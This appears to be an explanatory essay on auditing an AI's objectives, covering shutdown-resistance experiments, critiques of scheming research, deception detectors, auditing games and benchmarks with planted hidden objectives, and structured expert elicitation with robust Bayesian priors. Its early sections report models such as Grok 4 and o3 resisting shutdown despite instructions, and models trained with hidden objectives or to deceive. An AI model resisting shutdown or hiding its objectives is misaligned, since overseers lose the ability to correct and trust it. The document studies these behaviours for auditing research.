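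Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) recounts that three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if that interrupted the task lowered the rate to 67%, and telling it that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered it to 2%.

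Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues found rates of resistance as high as 97% despite an explicit instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a rerun on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the company's own models, with 1,000 episodes in each condition:

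| What Gemini was told | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

These rates aren't comparable with Palisade's. Google DeepMind counted a run as a failure unless the model immediately requested the next problem, so a model that looked around first and then complied would fail its test but pass Palisade's.

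The researchers concluded that Gemini was trying to finish its task and didn't know which instruction took priority. They see the experiment as evidence that ambiguous instructions can cause accidents, but not as strong evidence that models pursue goals of their own. They also tried the clarified instructions on o3 and o4-mini, and neither model resisted in tests of 500 episodes.

The rerun has two weaknesses. The clarified instructions also told Gemini to keep requesting the next problem, because it had sometimes tried to accept a shutdown by taking no further action. Some failures in the 84% condition may therefore have been attempts to comply, and clearer priorities may not fully explain the rise to 100%. The rerun also left out Grok 4, whose resistance had been the hardest to remove.

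### Palisade's reply

Palisade's researchers accept much of this. One of them replied that they had never claimed to find a survival drive, and agreed that the resistance comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. The title of their paper suggests the same explanation. They still disagree about how completely instructions solve the problem, because an instruction very similar to Google DeepMind's did not eliminate the resistance in every model they tested.

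The same researcher pointed out that a finding is weaker evidence the harder someone had to search for it. Suppose a model with no general tendency to resist shutdown would still resist in 5% of the set-ups a researcher might try, while a model with that tendency would resist in all of them. Finding resistance within two attempts would favour the tendency by about 10 to 1. Finding it at least once in 100 attempts would be almost no evidence, because a model without the tendency would also resist at least once with 99% probability. Palisade's researcher recalls finding the behaviour on roughly the second attempt, but accepts that outsiders could not have known this.

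### What 1,000 compliant episodes show

Google DeepMind's 1,000 compliant episodes are strong evidence against some kinds of survival drive and very weak evidence against others. Suppose that one hypothesis is that Gemini always complies when its instructions are clear, and the other is that a drive makes it resist in some fraction r of episodes. The first hypothesis predicts 1,000 compliant episodes with certainty. The second predicts them with probability:

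(1 − r)^1000

The Bayes factor in favour of "always complies" is 1 divided by that number. If the auditor doesn't know r and considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, they have to average the probability over all those rates, which gives 1/1,001.

| How often the drive would act | Bayes factor for "always complies" | Probability of a drive, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of episodes | About 23,000 | 0.004% |
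| 0.1% of episodes | 2.7 | 27% |
| 0.01% of episodes | 1.1 | 48% |
| Unknown, spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1,001 | 0.1% |

Two auditors who both start with a 50% probability that Gemini has a survival drive can finish at 0.1% and 27% after the same 1,000 episodes, because they expect such a drive to show itself at different rates. Spreading probability evenly across all possible rates isn't neutral, since it gives only a 1% probability to rates below 1%. An auditor who does this has mostly tested whether Gemini resists often. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against a drive that acts 0.1% of the time would take about 6,900 compliant episodes.

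The calculation treats the episodes as independent draws at a fixed rate. All 1,000 used the same instructions, so they measure how consistently Gemini responds to one prompt and can't rule out resistance under another. In Palisade's experiments, changing the wording reduced Grok 4's resistance rate from 67% to 2%, a much larger difference than repeating one prompt would be likely to reveal.

The calculation also covers only a drive strong enough to override clear instructions. A drive that always gives way to them would produce the same 1,000 compliant episodes, so its Bayes factor is 1. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the results are compatible with a mild preference for self-preservation, and advises readers not to let this experiment change their priors much.

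### Different readings of the same results

Some readers of the rerun thought it missed the point. One commenter argued that the models had worked out that being shut down would stop them from reaching their goal, but gave more weight to explicit instructions. A system can use this kind of reasoning, called instrumental reasoning, without valuing survival for its own sake, because staying switched on is useful for almost any goal. The commenter expects such reasoning to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks, and doubts that developers can write an instruction against every harmful form of it.

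One of the rerun's authors answered that the models needed to apply this reasoning only narrowly, to the one task they had been told to finish. The commenter saw no difference between narrow and general reasoning here, since a model that repeats the narrow reasoning in every new task will behave as if it had a general drive.

Both explanations predict every row of Google DeepMind's results, so the experiment isn't evidence for one over the other. The author noticed this too, and remarked that the commenter had expected instrumental reasoning on theoretical grounds and still did. The author called this "completely reasonable" but said it had little to do with whether Palisade's work added evidence.

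The practical disagreement was about how well instructions can control an AI. The author thinks the worst outcomes become much easier to avoid if people can set an AI's goals and limits in plain language each time they use it. The commenter predicted that a general statement, such as telling the model that its real goal is to obey the user's intent, would not have removed the resistance. The author agreed, but attributed this to the strange situation, in which the model couldn't infer what the user intended.

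Another exchange was about how likely an obedient model would be to act as Gemini did. A commenter asked whether someone taking a maths quiz would try to hide their pen after being told to let go of it if anybody came to take it. One of the researchers compared the experiment to an escape room instead, where a voice announcing that the game will end if you take the key sounds like part of the puzzle. Gemini failed to comply immediately 16% of the time after a warning. Confusion is enough to explain this if an obedient but puzzled model would fail equally often, but there must be another cause if such a model would fail only 1% of the time.

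Gemini's written reasoning gives the escape-room reading some support. In 89% of the failures after a warning, the reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. However, Google DeepMind doesn't report how often this possibility came up when Gemini complied. If that figure was also near 89%, the suspicion wouldn't explain the failures.

Thorstad argues that Palisade's results do little to support a more specific hypothesis, that future AI systems will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The models faced one kind of task in which nothing serious was at stake, most of the resistance that persisted despite instructions came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions reduced it further. He suggests that most of the results from the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. His argument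 is compatible with Palisade's conclusion that some models sometimes resist.

### The comparison with ape-language research

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute think expectations have shaped this whole area of research. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), their paper, compares studies of AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

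A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Her trainers could take this as an invented compound word, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would interpret for wild chimpanzees. But one of Nim's longest sequences, at 16 signs, was a repeated plea for an orange, and when Terrace recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting them without realising it.

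Terrace started out as hopeful as his colleagues, so a more sceptical prior can't explain his different conclusion. His method changed, and the new one could produce evidence against his hopes.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on scheming: a reliance on anecdotes, too few control conditions, unclear theories and language that assumes the models have intentions. In one study of models playing a strong chess program, the researchers defined hacking to include unexpected moves, reasoning that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though it might also have been playing badly.

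They make a related point about shutdown experiments. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver between them. Nobody would find that alarming, but it has the same structure as a model wavering between finishing a task and shutting down. They propose comparing the two cases to see how much of the apparent resistance to shutdown is ordinary confusion over conflicting instructions.

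Summerfield and colleagues also argue that the researchers belong to a small, close community that expects very powerful AI soon, which creates a risk of groupthink. That is plausible, but they don't measure how far such beliefs have changed any result. They accept that some studies have good controls, and that the comparison with chimpanzees fails in one respect, because AI systems are improving quickly and chimpanzees were not.

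They also answer the objection that, with so much at stake, researchers should accept any sign of scheming as evidence. They reply that the importance of an outcome shouldn't change how anyone assesses the evidence for it.

### When is a false statement deception?

Disagreements about intent also affect auditors' tools. A deception detector is a method for telling when an AI is trying to mislead someone, for instance from its internal activations. To measure its accuracy, researchers need examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such examples don't yet exist for the strategic kind of deception that matters most. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Nanda also worked on the shutdown rerun.

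One difficulty is telling whether a model is deliberately deceiving someone or just repeating a learned response. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be trying to mislead her, or it may have only learned to produce wrong answers when it sees her name.

Role-play is another difficulty. In one test scenario, a model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that everything was secure, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, including a description of its character's posture. It may have been writing fiction with no intention of misleading anyone.

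A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. They think Gemini may have believed the claim, in which case it wasn't lying.

Whether evaluators label role-play as deception can decide how good a detector looks. Suppose a model makes 100 false statements, 60 of them in obviously fictional scenes, and a detector flags 10 of those 60 and 35 of the other 40. Using the same detector and transcripts, an evaluator who counts role-play as deception will report that the detector catches 45% of cases, while one who doesn't will report that it catches 88%, with false alarms on 17% of the fictional statements.

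### Auditing a model with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these arguments by planting an objective in a model and asking others to find it. Marks and colleagues did this with the model they had trained to please graders. Four teams tried to explain its behaviour without knowing how it was trained. To succeed, a team had to trace the behaviour to the graders' supposed errors and list more than 90% of them.

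The decisive step was discovering that the model had learned about these errors from invented documents:

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours to the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | 31 |
| 3 | The same, but without sparse autoencoders | 10 |
| 4 | Could only send prompts and read replies | Not found after more than 70 |

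Teams 1 and 2 had the same access, but one needed about twenty times as many hours as the other. This gap overstates the usual variation between auditors, because the organisers formed the two teams by splitting a single team after one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes.

The auditors knew that there was something to find. Their instructions referred to "our design of the model organism" (a model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw) and said that the organisers believed they knew the right answers. The wording also gave Team 1 a lead. The team's successful researcher gave the model a sentence saying that the assistant "exhibits potentially concerning behaviors", a phrase close to one in the instructions, and examined which internal features became active. One of those features led the researcher to the documents.

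Even so, the auditors followed some false leads. Two teams investigated why the model thought the year was 2025, and some looked for secret messages in the population figures and atomic numbers that it kept inserting. The organisers deducted a point for every unrelated behaviour on a team's final list. But the only model they gave the teams had a hidden objective, so the game can't show how often auditors would wrongly conclude that a model has one.

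### What AuditBench adds

*AuditBench* repeats the exercise on a much larger scale. Its 56 main models cover 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model not to confess. The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

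Using ordinary conversation alone, the auditor identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. A tool meant to make the target more honest lowered it to 22.3%, partly because targets often reported problems they didn't have, which the auditor then investigated. Average success across the tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the target had been trained.

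One comparison comes close to changing the auditor's expectations while keeping the target the same. In some runs, the auditor could read summaries of conversations between the target and Petri, another automated auditing tool. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give a model opportunities for serious sabotage. In half of the runs where the auditor read the summaries, it then tested ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which it almost never considered on its own.

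Having the summaries available made the auditor better at recognising some behaviours and worse at recognising others. It recognised a model that defers to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without them. For a model that withholds information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 of 64 runs with the summaries and 60 without them. Its overall success rate was 35.5% without the summaries and 30.9% with them. In runs where the auditor read the summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often, so some of the harm may have come from doing less work.

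Expectations can also affect how an auditor interprets good evidence. One planted behaviour was growing steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the auditor took it for sycophancy, a more familiar problem.

*AuditBench* tells its auditor that the target has a planted behaviour and allows it ten guesses, with no penalty for wrong ones. Every model in its main results has a planted behaviour. The results therefore show which tools help an auditor who already knows there is something to find, but they don't give the false-alarm rate that a real audit would need.

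The missing false-alarm rate can matter more than the tool. Suppose 5% of models have a hidden objective, and an auditor reports one in 58% of those models. If the auditor also reports one in 5% of clean models, the probability that a reported objective exists is 38%. If the false-alarm rate is 30%, that probability falls to 9%. An auditor who believes that every target has something hidden would probably have the higher rate, because they would always look for a sinister explanation of odd behaviour.

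### Twenty-nine analyses of one data set

Research outside AI gives some idea of how much conclusions can vary when the evidence is the same. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same football records and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means no difference.

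The teams in Silberzahn and colleagues' study made different modelling choices, including 21 combinations of control variables. In an AI audit, the closest equivalents are the choice of features and the behavioural model. Neither the analysts' prior beliefs about the question nor their expertise explained much of the variation in their results.

This is the only one of these studies that gave everyone identical data and measured their beliefs separately, but it didn't assign those beliefs at random, and it was about football. In the shutdown dispute, the two groups used different instructions, sets of models and definitions of compliance, so we can't tell how much of their disagreement came from priors. The teams in the blind auditing game differed in access and skills. The Petri comparison in *AuditBench* used the same target and auditor throughout, but the summaries supplied evidence as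 well as expectations.

To isolate the effect of prior assumptions, researchers could give all auditors the same transcripts and tools, then randomly assign some to be told that hidden objectives are common and others that they are rare. Some of the audited models would need to have no hidden objective. Researchers would also have to keep the auditors' incentives the same, since experts can be swayed by who hired them.

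## How can priors be drawn from experts in a disciplined way?

An auditor can collect prior assumptions openly, from several people, before anyone sees the evidence. Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for turning experts' judgements into probabilities while limiting known biases. SHELF, Cooke's classical model and the IDEA protocol are three such procedures, and they differ mainly in how they handle disagreement.

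### SHELF

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, is meant to produce a single distribution that the whole group of experts accepts. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) describe the steps in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*. They adapted the steps to plan a trial of a new test for motor neurone disease.

A facilitator first trains the experts in probability, using a practice question. The experts declare their expertise, their sources of evidence and any vested interests. Each expert then works alone and gives five numbers for the unknown quantity: the lowest and highest plausible values, the median and the two quartiles. The expert should think there is a 25% chance that the truth is below the lower quartile and a 25% chance that it is above the upper one. The facilitator asks for the extremes first, because people who start with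 a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

The facilitator fits a probability distribution to each expert's numbers, shows the distributions to the group and leads a discussion of why they differ. The group then agrees on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after seeing the evidence and hearing the discussion, which the experts can do even if their own opinions still differ. The facilitator tells them what the agreed distribution implies in practice, and they can revise it.

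*Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects*, a European food safety assessment, stresses that the result of expert elicitation is not an average or a compromise, and cites advice to use no more than six to eight experts.

The main danger of group discussion is that it may make experts overconfident. The SHELF distributions in Williams and colleagues' study tended to be narrower than those from mathematical averaging, which could mean that the discussion had either informed the experts or made them overconfident. In *Pain score distribution*, a study of elbow surgery, the facilitator calculated an equal-weight average of the experts' individual curves and kept it hidden from them, as a benchmark in case the discussion narrowed the range without good reason.

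### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, uses a test instead of a group discussion. The experts answer the questions of interest and also "seed" questions, whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each question, an expert usually gives three values, which she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If she is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers will fall below her lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above her highest value.

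Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scoring. The first step is to measure how far the actual shares are from the expected ones:

T = 2 × number of seed questions × sum over the four ranges of [actual share × ln(actual share / expected share)]

The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. An information score rewards narrow ranges. The two determine the expert's weight in the combined distribution:

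weight ∝ calibration score × information score

Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The standard method chooses the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions.

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. One true answer falls below the first expert's lowest value, four fall in one of her middle ranges, and five fall in the other. Her calibration score is 0.68. The second expert gives narrower ranges. Three true answers fall below his lowest value, two fall in each middle range, and three fall above his highest value. His calibration score is 0.0018. Even if his information score is twice hers because his ranges are narrower, she gets about 190 times his weight.

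Experts often have poor calibration scores. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate. Calleo reanalysed 45 published studies and found that 75% of the 453 experts had a calibration score below 0.05.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a variation on the Delphi method, in which experts answer over several rounds and see a summary of one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds.

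*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) recommends the IDEA protocol for estimating AI risks. Experts first study the question and answer it alone. They then discuss their answers and make a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the results. Each estimate has four parts: a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. Letting experts state their own confidence, instead of asking everyone for a 90% range, is meant to reduce overconfidence.

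The discussion is for sharing evidence and checking whether everyone understands the question in the same way. The experts don't have to agree by the end. Some may still misunderstand the question afterwards. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of AI and cybercrime that excluded two experts' answers because the experts had misread the question.

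### Does weighting experts by performance help?

In 44 of the 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens compared, the performance weights used in Cooke's model scored higher than equal weights. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison scored the weights with the same formula and seed questions that had produced them, which gave performance weighting a built-in advantage.

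A fairer test would use the questions of interest, but *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* notes that this is rarely possible. Researchers can instead set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the rest.

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) compared ways of making point predictions from expert judgments, using data on 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Their baseline was the average of the experts' medians. Combining the experts' whole distributions and taking the median of the result improved on that baseline by 46% with equal weights and by 65% with performance weights. Most of the gain therefore came from using whole distributions, which requires no seed questions.

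Williams and colleagues compared the methods directly, using three experts and ten seed questions. They tested Cooke's method on each question using weights set from the other nine.

| | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
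| Cooke's model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

Every method of combining the experts' judgments beat every individual expert on both the logarithmic and quadratic scores, which assess the whole distribution. The ranking of the methods is much less certain because there were so few experts and questions. SHELF also had an advantage because the experts had already answered the questions once and could then discuss them.

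The same study shows that performance weights can depend heavily on a few seed questions. Cooke's model gave one of the three experts no weight. Four of the ten seed questions asked for a number of patients per 100,000 instead of a percentage, and on those four, that expert's answers were very different from the others'. Without them, the same expert would have had the largest weight, at 45%. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

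The choice of cut-off may matter as much as the weights. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts, some of them badly calibrated, who answered 20 seed questions. Performance weights without a cut-off reduced the error on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. The standard version, with its optimised cut-off, put almost all the weight on one or two experts and reduced the error little or not at all.

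*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports a similar pattern when the experts are language models. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, and Cooke's weights were most useful when some were unreliable. An auditor with a small panel and ten seed questions has little reason to trust performance weights alone. It would be safer to calculate the result with both equal and performance weights and report any difference.

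### Why experts should predict behaviour

These procedures help only if the experts can answer the question. "How much weight does this assistant place on flattery?" is a bad question because the answer depends on the units of the flattery scale and on the assumed α. Experts also have no everyday experience of reward weights, and the organisers could rarely score the answers because they would rarely know the true weight.

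A better question is how often the assistant will choose the more flattering of two otherwise identical replies. Experts can picture this choice, and an auditor can later count how often the assistant makes it.

Some auditors may try to avoid the problem by giving the weight a very wide, "vague" prior, believing that it assumes very little. Suppose the prior is Gaussian, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10. If α is 1 and the two replies differ by one unit of flattery, the noisy-choice formula becomes:

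probability of choosing the flattering reply = 1 / (1 + e^(−weight))

This probability is below 5% or above 95% whenever the weight is more than 2.94 from zero. Under the vague prior, the chance of such a weight is about 77%, so the auditor has assumed that the assistant probably has an almost fixed preference one way or the other.

| Standard deviation of the weight | Prior probability that the assistant makes the same choice more than 95% of the time |
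|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 100 | 98% |

If the auditor considered every choice probability from 0% to 100% equally likely, the figure would be 10%. A Gaussian prior needs a standard deviation of about 1.8 to match that.

Asking experts about behaviour and then converting their answers to weights avoids this problem. Say an expert thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant would choose the flattering reply between 60% and 80% of the time, a 25% chance that it would do so less often, and a 25% chance that it would do so more often. With α at 1, the 60% and 80% limits correspond to weights of 0.41 and 1.39, which fit a Gaussian with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.73. With α at 3, the mean and standard deviation are both a third as large. The expert's judgement is the same in both cases, and anyone who disagrees about α can redo the conversion.

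In their medical study, Williams and colleagues asked doctors what proportion of patients would test positive, then used the answers to draw a picture of 100 example patients, coloured by test result. Doctors who thought the picture looked wrong could change their numbers. An auditor could likewise show experts 100 simulated choices by the assistant.

However, predictions of behaviour don't fully determine a prior over objectives. In the business-plan test, the auditor gave approval-seeking a 10% probability and expected the assistant to hide the flaw 60% of the time if it sought approval and 10% if it didn't, which makes the predicted rate of hiding 15%. A colleague who gives approval-seeking a 50% probability, with hiding rates of 25% and 5%, also predicts 15%. Once the assistant hides the flaw, the auditor's probability of approval-seeking rises to 40% and the colleague's to 83%.

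The auditor therefore has to ask separately how each kind of assistant would behave and how common each kind is. Researchers can check the first answer by training assistants of each kind. Nobody can yet look up how often ordinary training produces an approval-seeker, so the second answer is a matter of judgement.

### What researchers have done with AI so far

Several teams have used structured elicitation to estimate the risks of AI. Their studies show how the procedures work in a field with little data, though they weren't designed to establish any particular system's objectives.

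In a pilot study, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with the help of a language model. They told the experts that the chance without such help was 25%, and showed them the hardest cybersecurity task that the hypothetical model could solve. Of the 20 experts invited, seven answered every question. Those seven put the chance at 30% to 35% with the language models of early 2025, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

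In a larger project from December 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks, each combining the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. They invited 43 experts to join an IDEA study, and nine accepted. The study covered only one of the models, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, because even that required 50 estimates from each expert in each round.

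The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert apparently ignored the baseline without AI and gave a value three times lower than that baseline. Another gave the same answer however capable the hypothetical AI was.

For the other eight attack models, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware model, where they could compare its estimates with human ones, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower, and its implied increase in total risk was sometimes less than a tenth of the human figure. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

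Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested language models as panellists more thoroughly. Each panel had five simulated experts. In the comparisons with human studies, these experts revised their answers after a simulated mediator summarised the first round. To get questions with known answers, the researchers hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel to predict it from the other agents' scores. For the two most advanced models, the correlation between predicted and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. When they also withheld the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation fell below zero on two of the three benchmarks.

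The panels also came fairly close to human experts. On the malware question from the pilot study, GPT-5.1's answers differed from those of one human group by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6.

The simulated experts were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true benchmark score only 39% to 80% of the time. When one model played different characters, their estimates differed by just 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 after the mediator's summary. Estimates from two models playing the same character still differed by 4.4 points after the summary. Five characters played by one model are therefore a poor substitute for five independent experts.

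Researchers can cheaply question simulated panels again. Lorenz and Fritz noticed that the panels' estimates of ransom payments were too low. They read the reasoning and found that most panellists had started from the average payment across all attacks, including those where the victim paid nothing. When they reworded the question, most of the gap disappeared.

In the largest of these studies, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 human experts from 37 countries using a three-round Delphi process, and 214 of them completed every round. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

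The experts' average estimate was at least a 10% chance of harm at the top level for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies carried on as usual. For AI misalignment, the risk closest to what an objectives audit examines, the average estimate was 8 points lower, at 9%, if they took cost-effective precautions.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may have been unusually worried about AI, since some members had volunteered and all of them rated risks in their own fields. The experts also had no track record as forecasters. They disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks such as misalignment that have no historical rate to start from. Three rounds of feedback revealed this disagreement but did not resolve it.

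### A proposal for audits of objectives

An auditor could adapt these procedures to build a prior over an AI's objectives. The steps below are a proposal, though most are based on established practice in other fields.

A panel of six to eight people would be enough for a SHELF discussion. It should include researchers who train models, test their behaviour and study their internals, along with someone who doubts that language models have objectives at all. Fame is a poor basis for choosing them, since Cooke reports in the magazine Resources that experts' forecasting performance doesn't correlate with citations or status. The choice of who appoints the panel also matters, because that person may prefer a particular verdict.

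Each expert would privately write down the AI's possible objectives and the features needed to express them. The facilitator would combine the lists and add "a collection of habits" and "something not listed here". The auditor can't calculate a Bayes factor for an objective nobody has named, but the probability the experts give to the last entry would show how much the auditor's conclusion depends on the list being complete.

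The experts should finish this step and record their probabilities before they see any transcripts from the audit. Otherwise the same evidence may count twice. Suppose an expert moves from 10% to 40% after reading the business-plan reply, then reports 40% as a prior. When the auditor applies the Bayes factor for that same reply, the probability rises to 80%.

Models with planted objectives could supply the seed questions that Cooke's method uses to test experts. For example, the organisers could ask experts in how many of 100 conversations a model trained to flatter will praise a flawed business plan, then run the conversations to get the answer. *AuditBench* would be a natural starting point. The test should also include models with nothing planted in them, so that experts who see hidden objectives everywhere don't get good scores.

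Seed questions about the 56 models in *AuditBench* would not all be independent, because the models share behaviours and training methods. An expert who misjudges how one model learned to flatter will probably misjudge the other three models that flatter. Calleo shows that well-calibrated experts can look badly calibrated when seed questions share a common influence. In three social science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the underlying errors on every pair of questions have a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of questions would carry no more information than about 15 independent ones.

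An expert who is good at predicting how models with planted objectives behave may be bad at judging which objectives arise by accident. The scores mainly measure the first skill, so it would make sense to weight experts by score when combining their predictions of behaviour, and equally when combining their estimates of how common each objective is.

**Keeping disagreement.** Suppose one expert gives approval-seeking a 1% probability and another gives it 50%. The auditor then observes the reply with the Bayes factor of 6. There are several ways to combine the two views:

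| Method | Probability of approval-seeking |
|---|---|
| Update the first expert only | 6% |
| Update the second expert only | 86% |
| Update each expert, then average | 46% |
| Average the priors, then update | 67% |

If the auditor fails the assistant at any probability above 50%, the verdict depends on whether the auditor averages the experts' priors before updating or averages their updated probabilities afterwards. The two averages differ because the second expert had given the observed reply a higher probability, so averaging the priors first gives that expert more weight after the update. Neither average shows that one expert would confidently pass the assistant and the other would confidently fail it.

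Another common way to combine the experts' probabilities, multiplying them together, can hide even more. Williams and colleagues point out that if any expert gives a possibility zero probability, the combined probability is also zero. In an audit, one sceptic could therefore remove an objective from consideration.

The December 2025 cyber-risk project kept its experts' views separate for longer. Each simulation run took all its numbers from a single expert, so it never combined one person's estimate of the number of attackers with another's estimate of the damage. An auditor could go further and report a separate verdict for each expert. The experts' priors, and the ranges they gave when they couldn't settle on a number, would then be the starting point for a prior class.

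## How can an auditor compute the range of verdicts across many priors?

If one expert gives approval-seeking a prior probability of 1% and another gives it 50%, the auditor can apply Bayes' rule to every prior the panel can defend and report the lowest and highest answers, rather than choosing one expert's prior or averaging the two. The set of priors is called the prior class, and the span of the answers is the posterior range. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines the field behind this approach as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs.

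The low end of the range is the claim's lower probability. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021) explain in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* that if a claim has a lower probability of 80%, its posterior probability is at least 80% under every prior in the class.

The statistician Peter Walley went further in his 1991 work on imprecise probability by treating the set of priors as the belief itself. On his view, a person with little evidence need not have one exact prior, even an unstated one. The arithmetic is usually the same under either view. The auditor updates each prior separately, as *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) describes, and looks at the lowest and highest results.

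### Allowing for an error in the prior

Suppose an assistant's objective is to help users, to follow written rules or to please its graders. The auditor has a prior for each objective and has worked out how probable each one makes an observed reply:

| Objective | Prior | Probability of the reply | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps users | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 35.7% |
| Follows written rules | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 57.1% |
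| Pleases its graders | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 7.1% |

The products add up to 0.42, and each posterior is a product divided by that total.

Now suppose the auditor trusts this prior only 90%. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, study the class of priors with the form:

prior = (1 − ε) × base prior + ε × any other prior

Here ε is the share of the prior that may be wrong, in this case 0.1. (It has nothing to do with the ε in Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness.)

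To find the highest probability of "pleases its graders", the auditor has to decide where to put the loose 10%. Probability placed on that objective adds the same amount to the top and bottom of the fraction, which raises it. Probability placed anywhere else adds only to the bottom, which lowers it. The highest value therefore comes from putting the whole 10% on pleasing graders:

(0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.42 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.057 / 0.408 = 14.0%

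The lowest value comes from putting it all on the rival that best explains the reply, which is following rules:

(0.9 × 0.03) / (0.9 × 0.42 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.027 / 0.438 = 6.2%

The same reasoning works for any claim about the objective:

highest = [(1 − ε) × P + ε × L₁] / [(1 − ε) × M + ε × L₁]

lowest = [(1 − ε) × P] / [(1 − ε) × M + ε × L₂]

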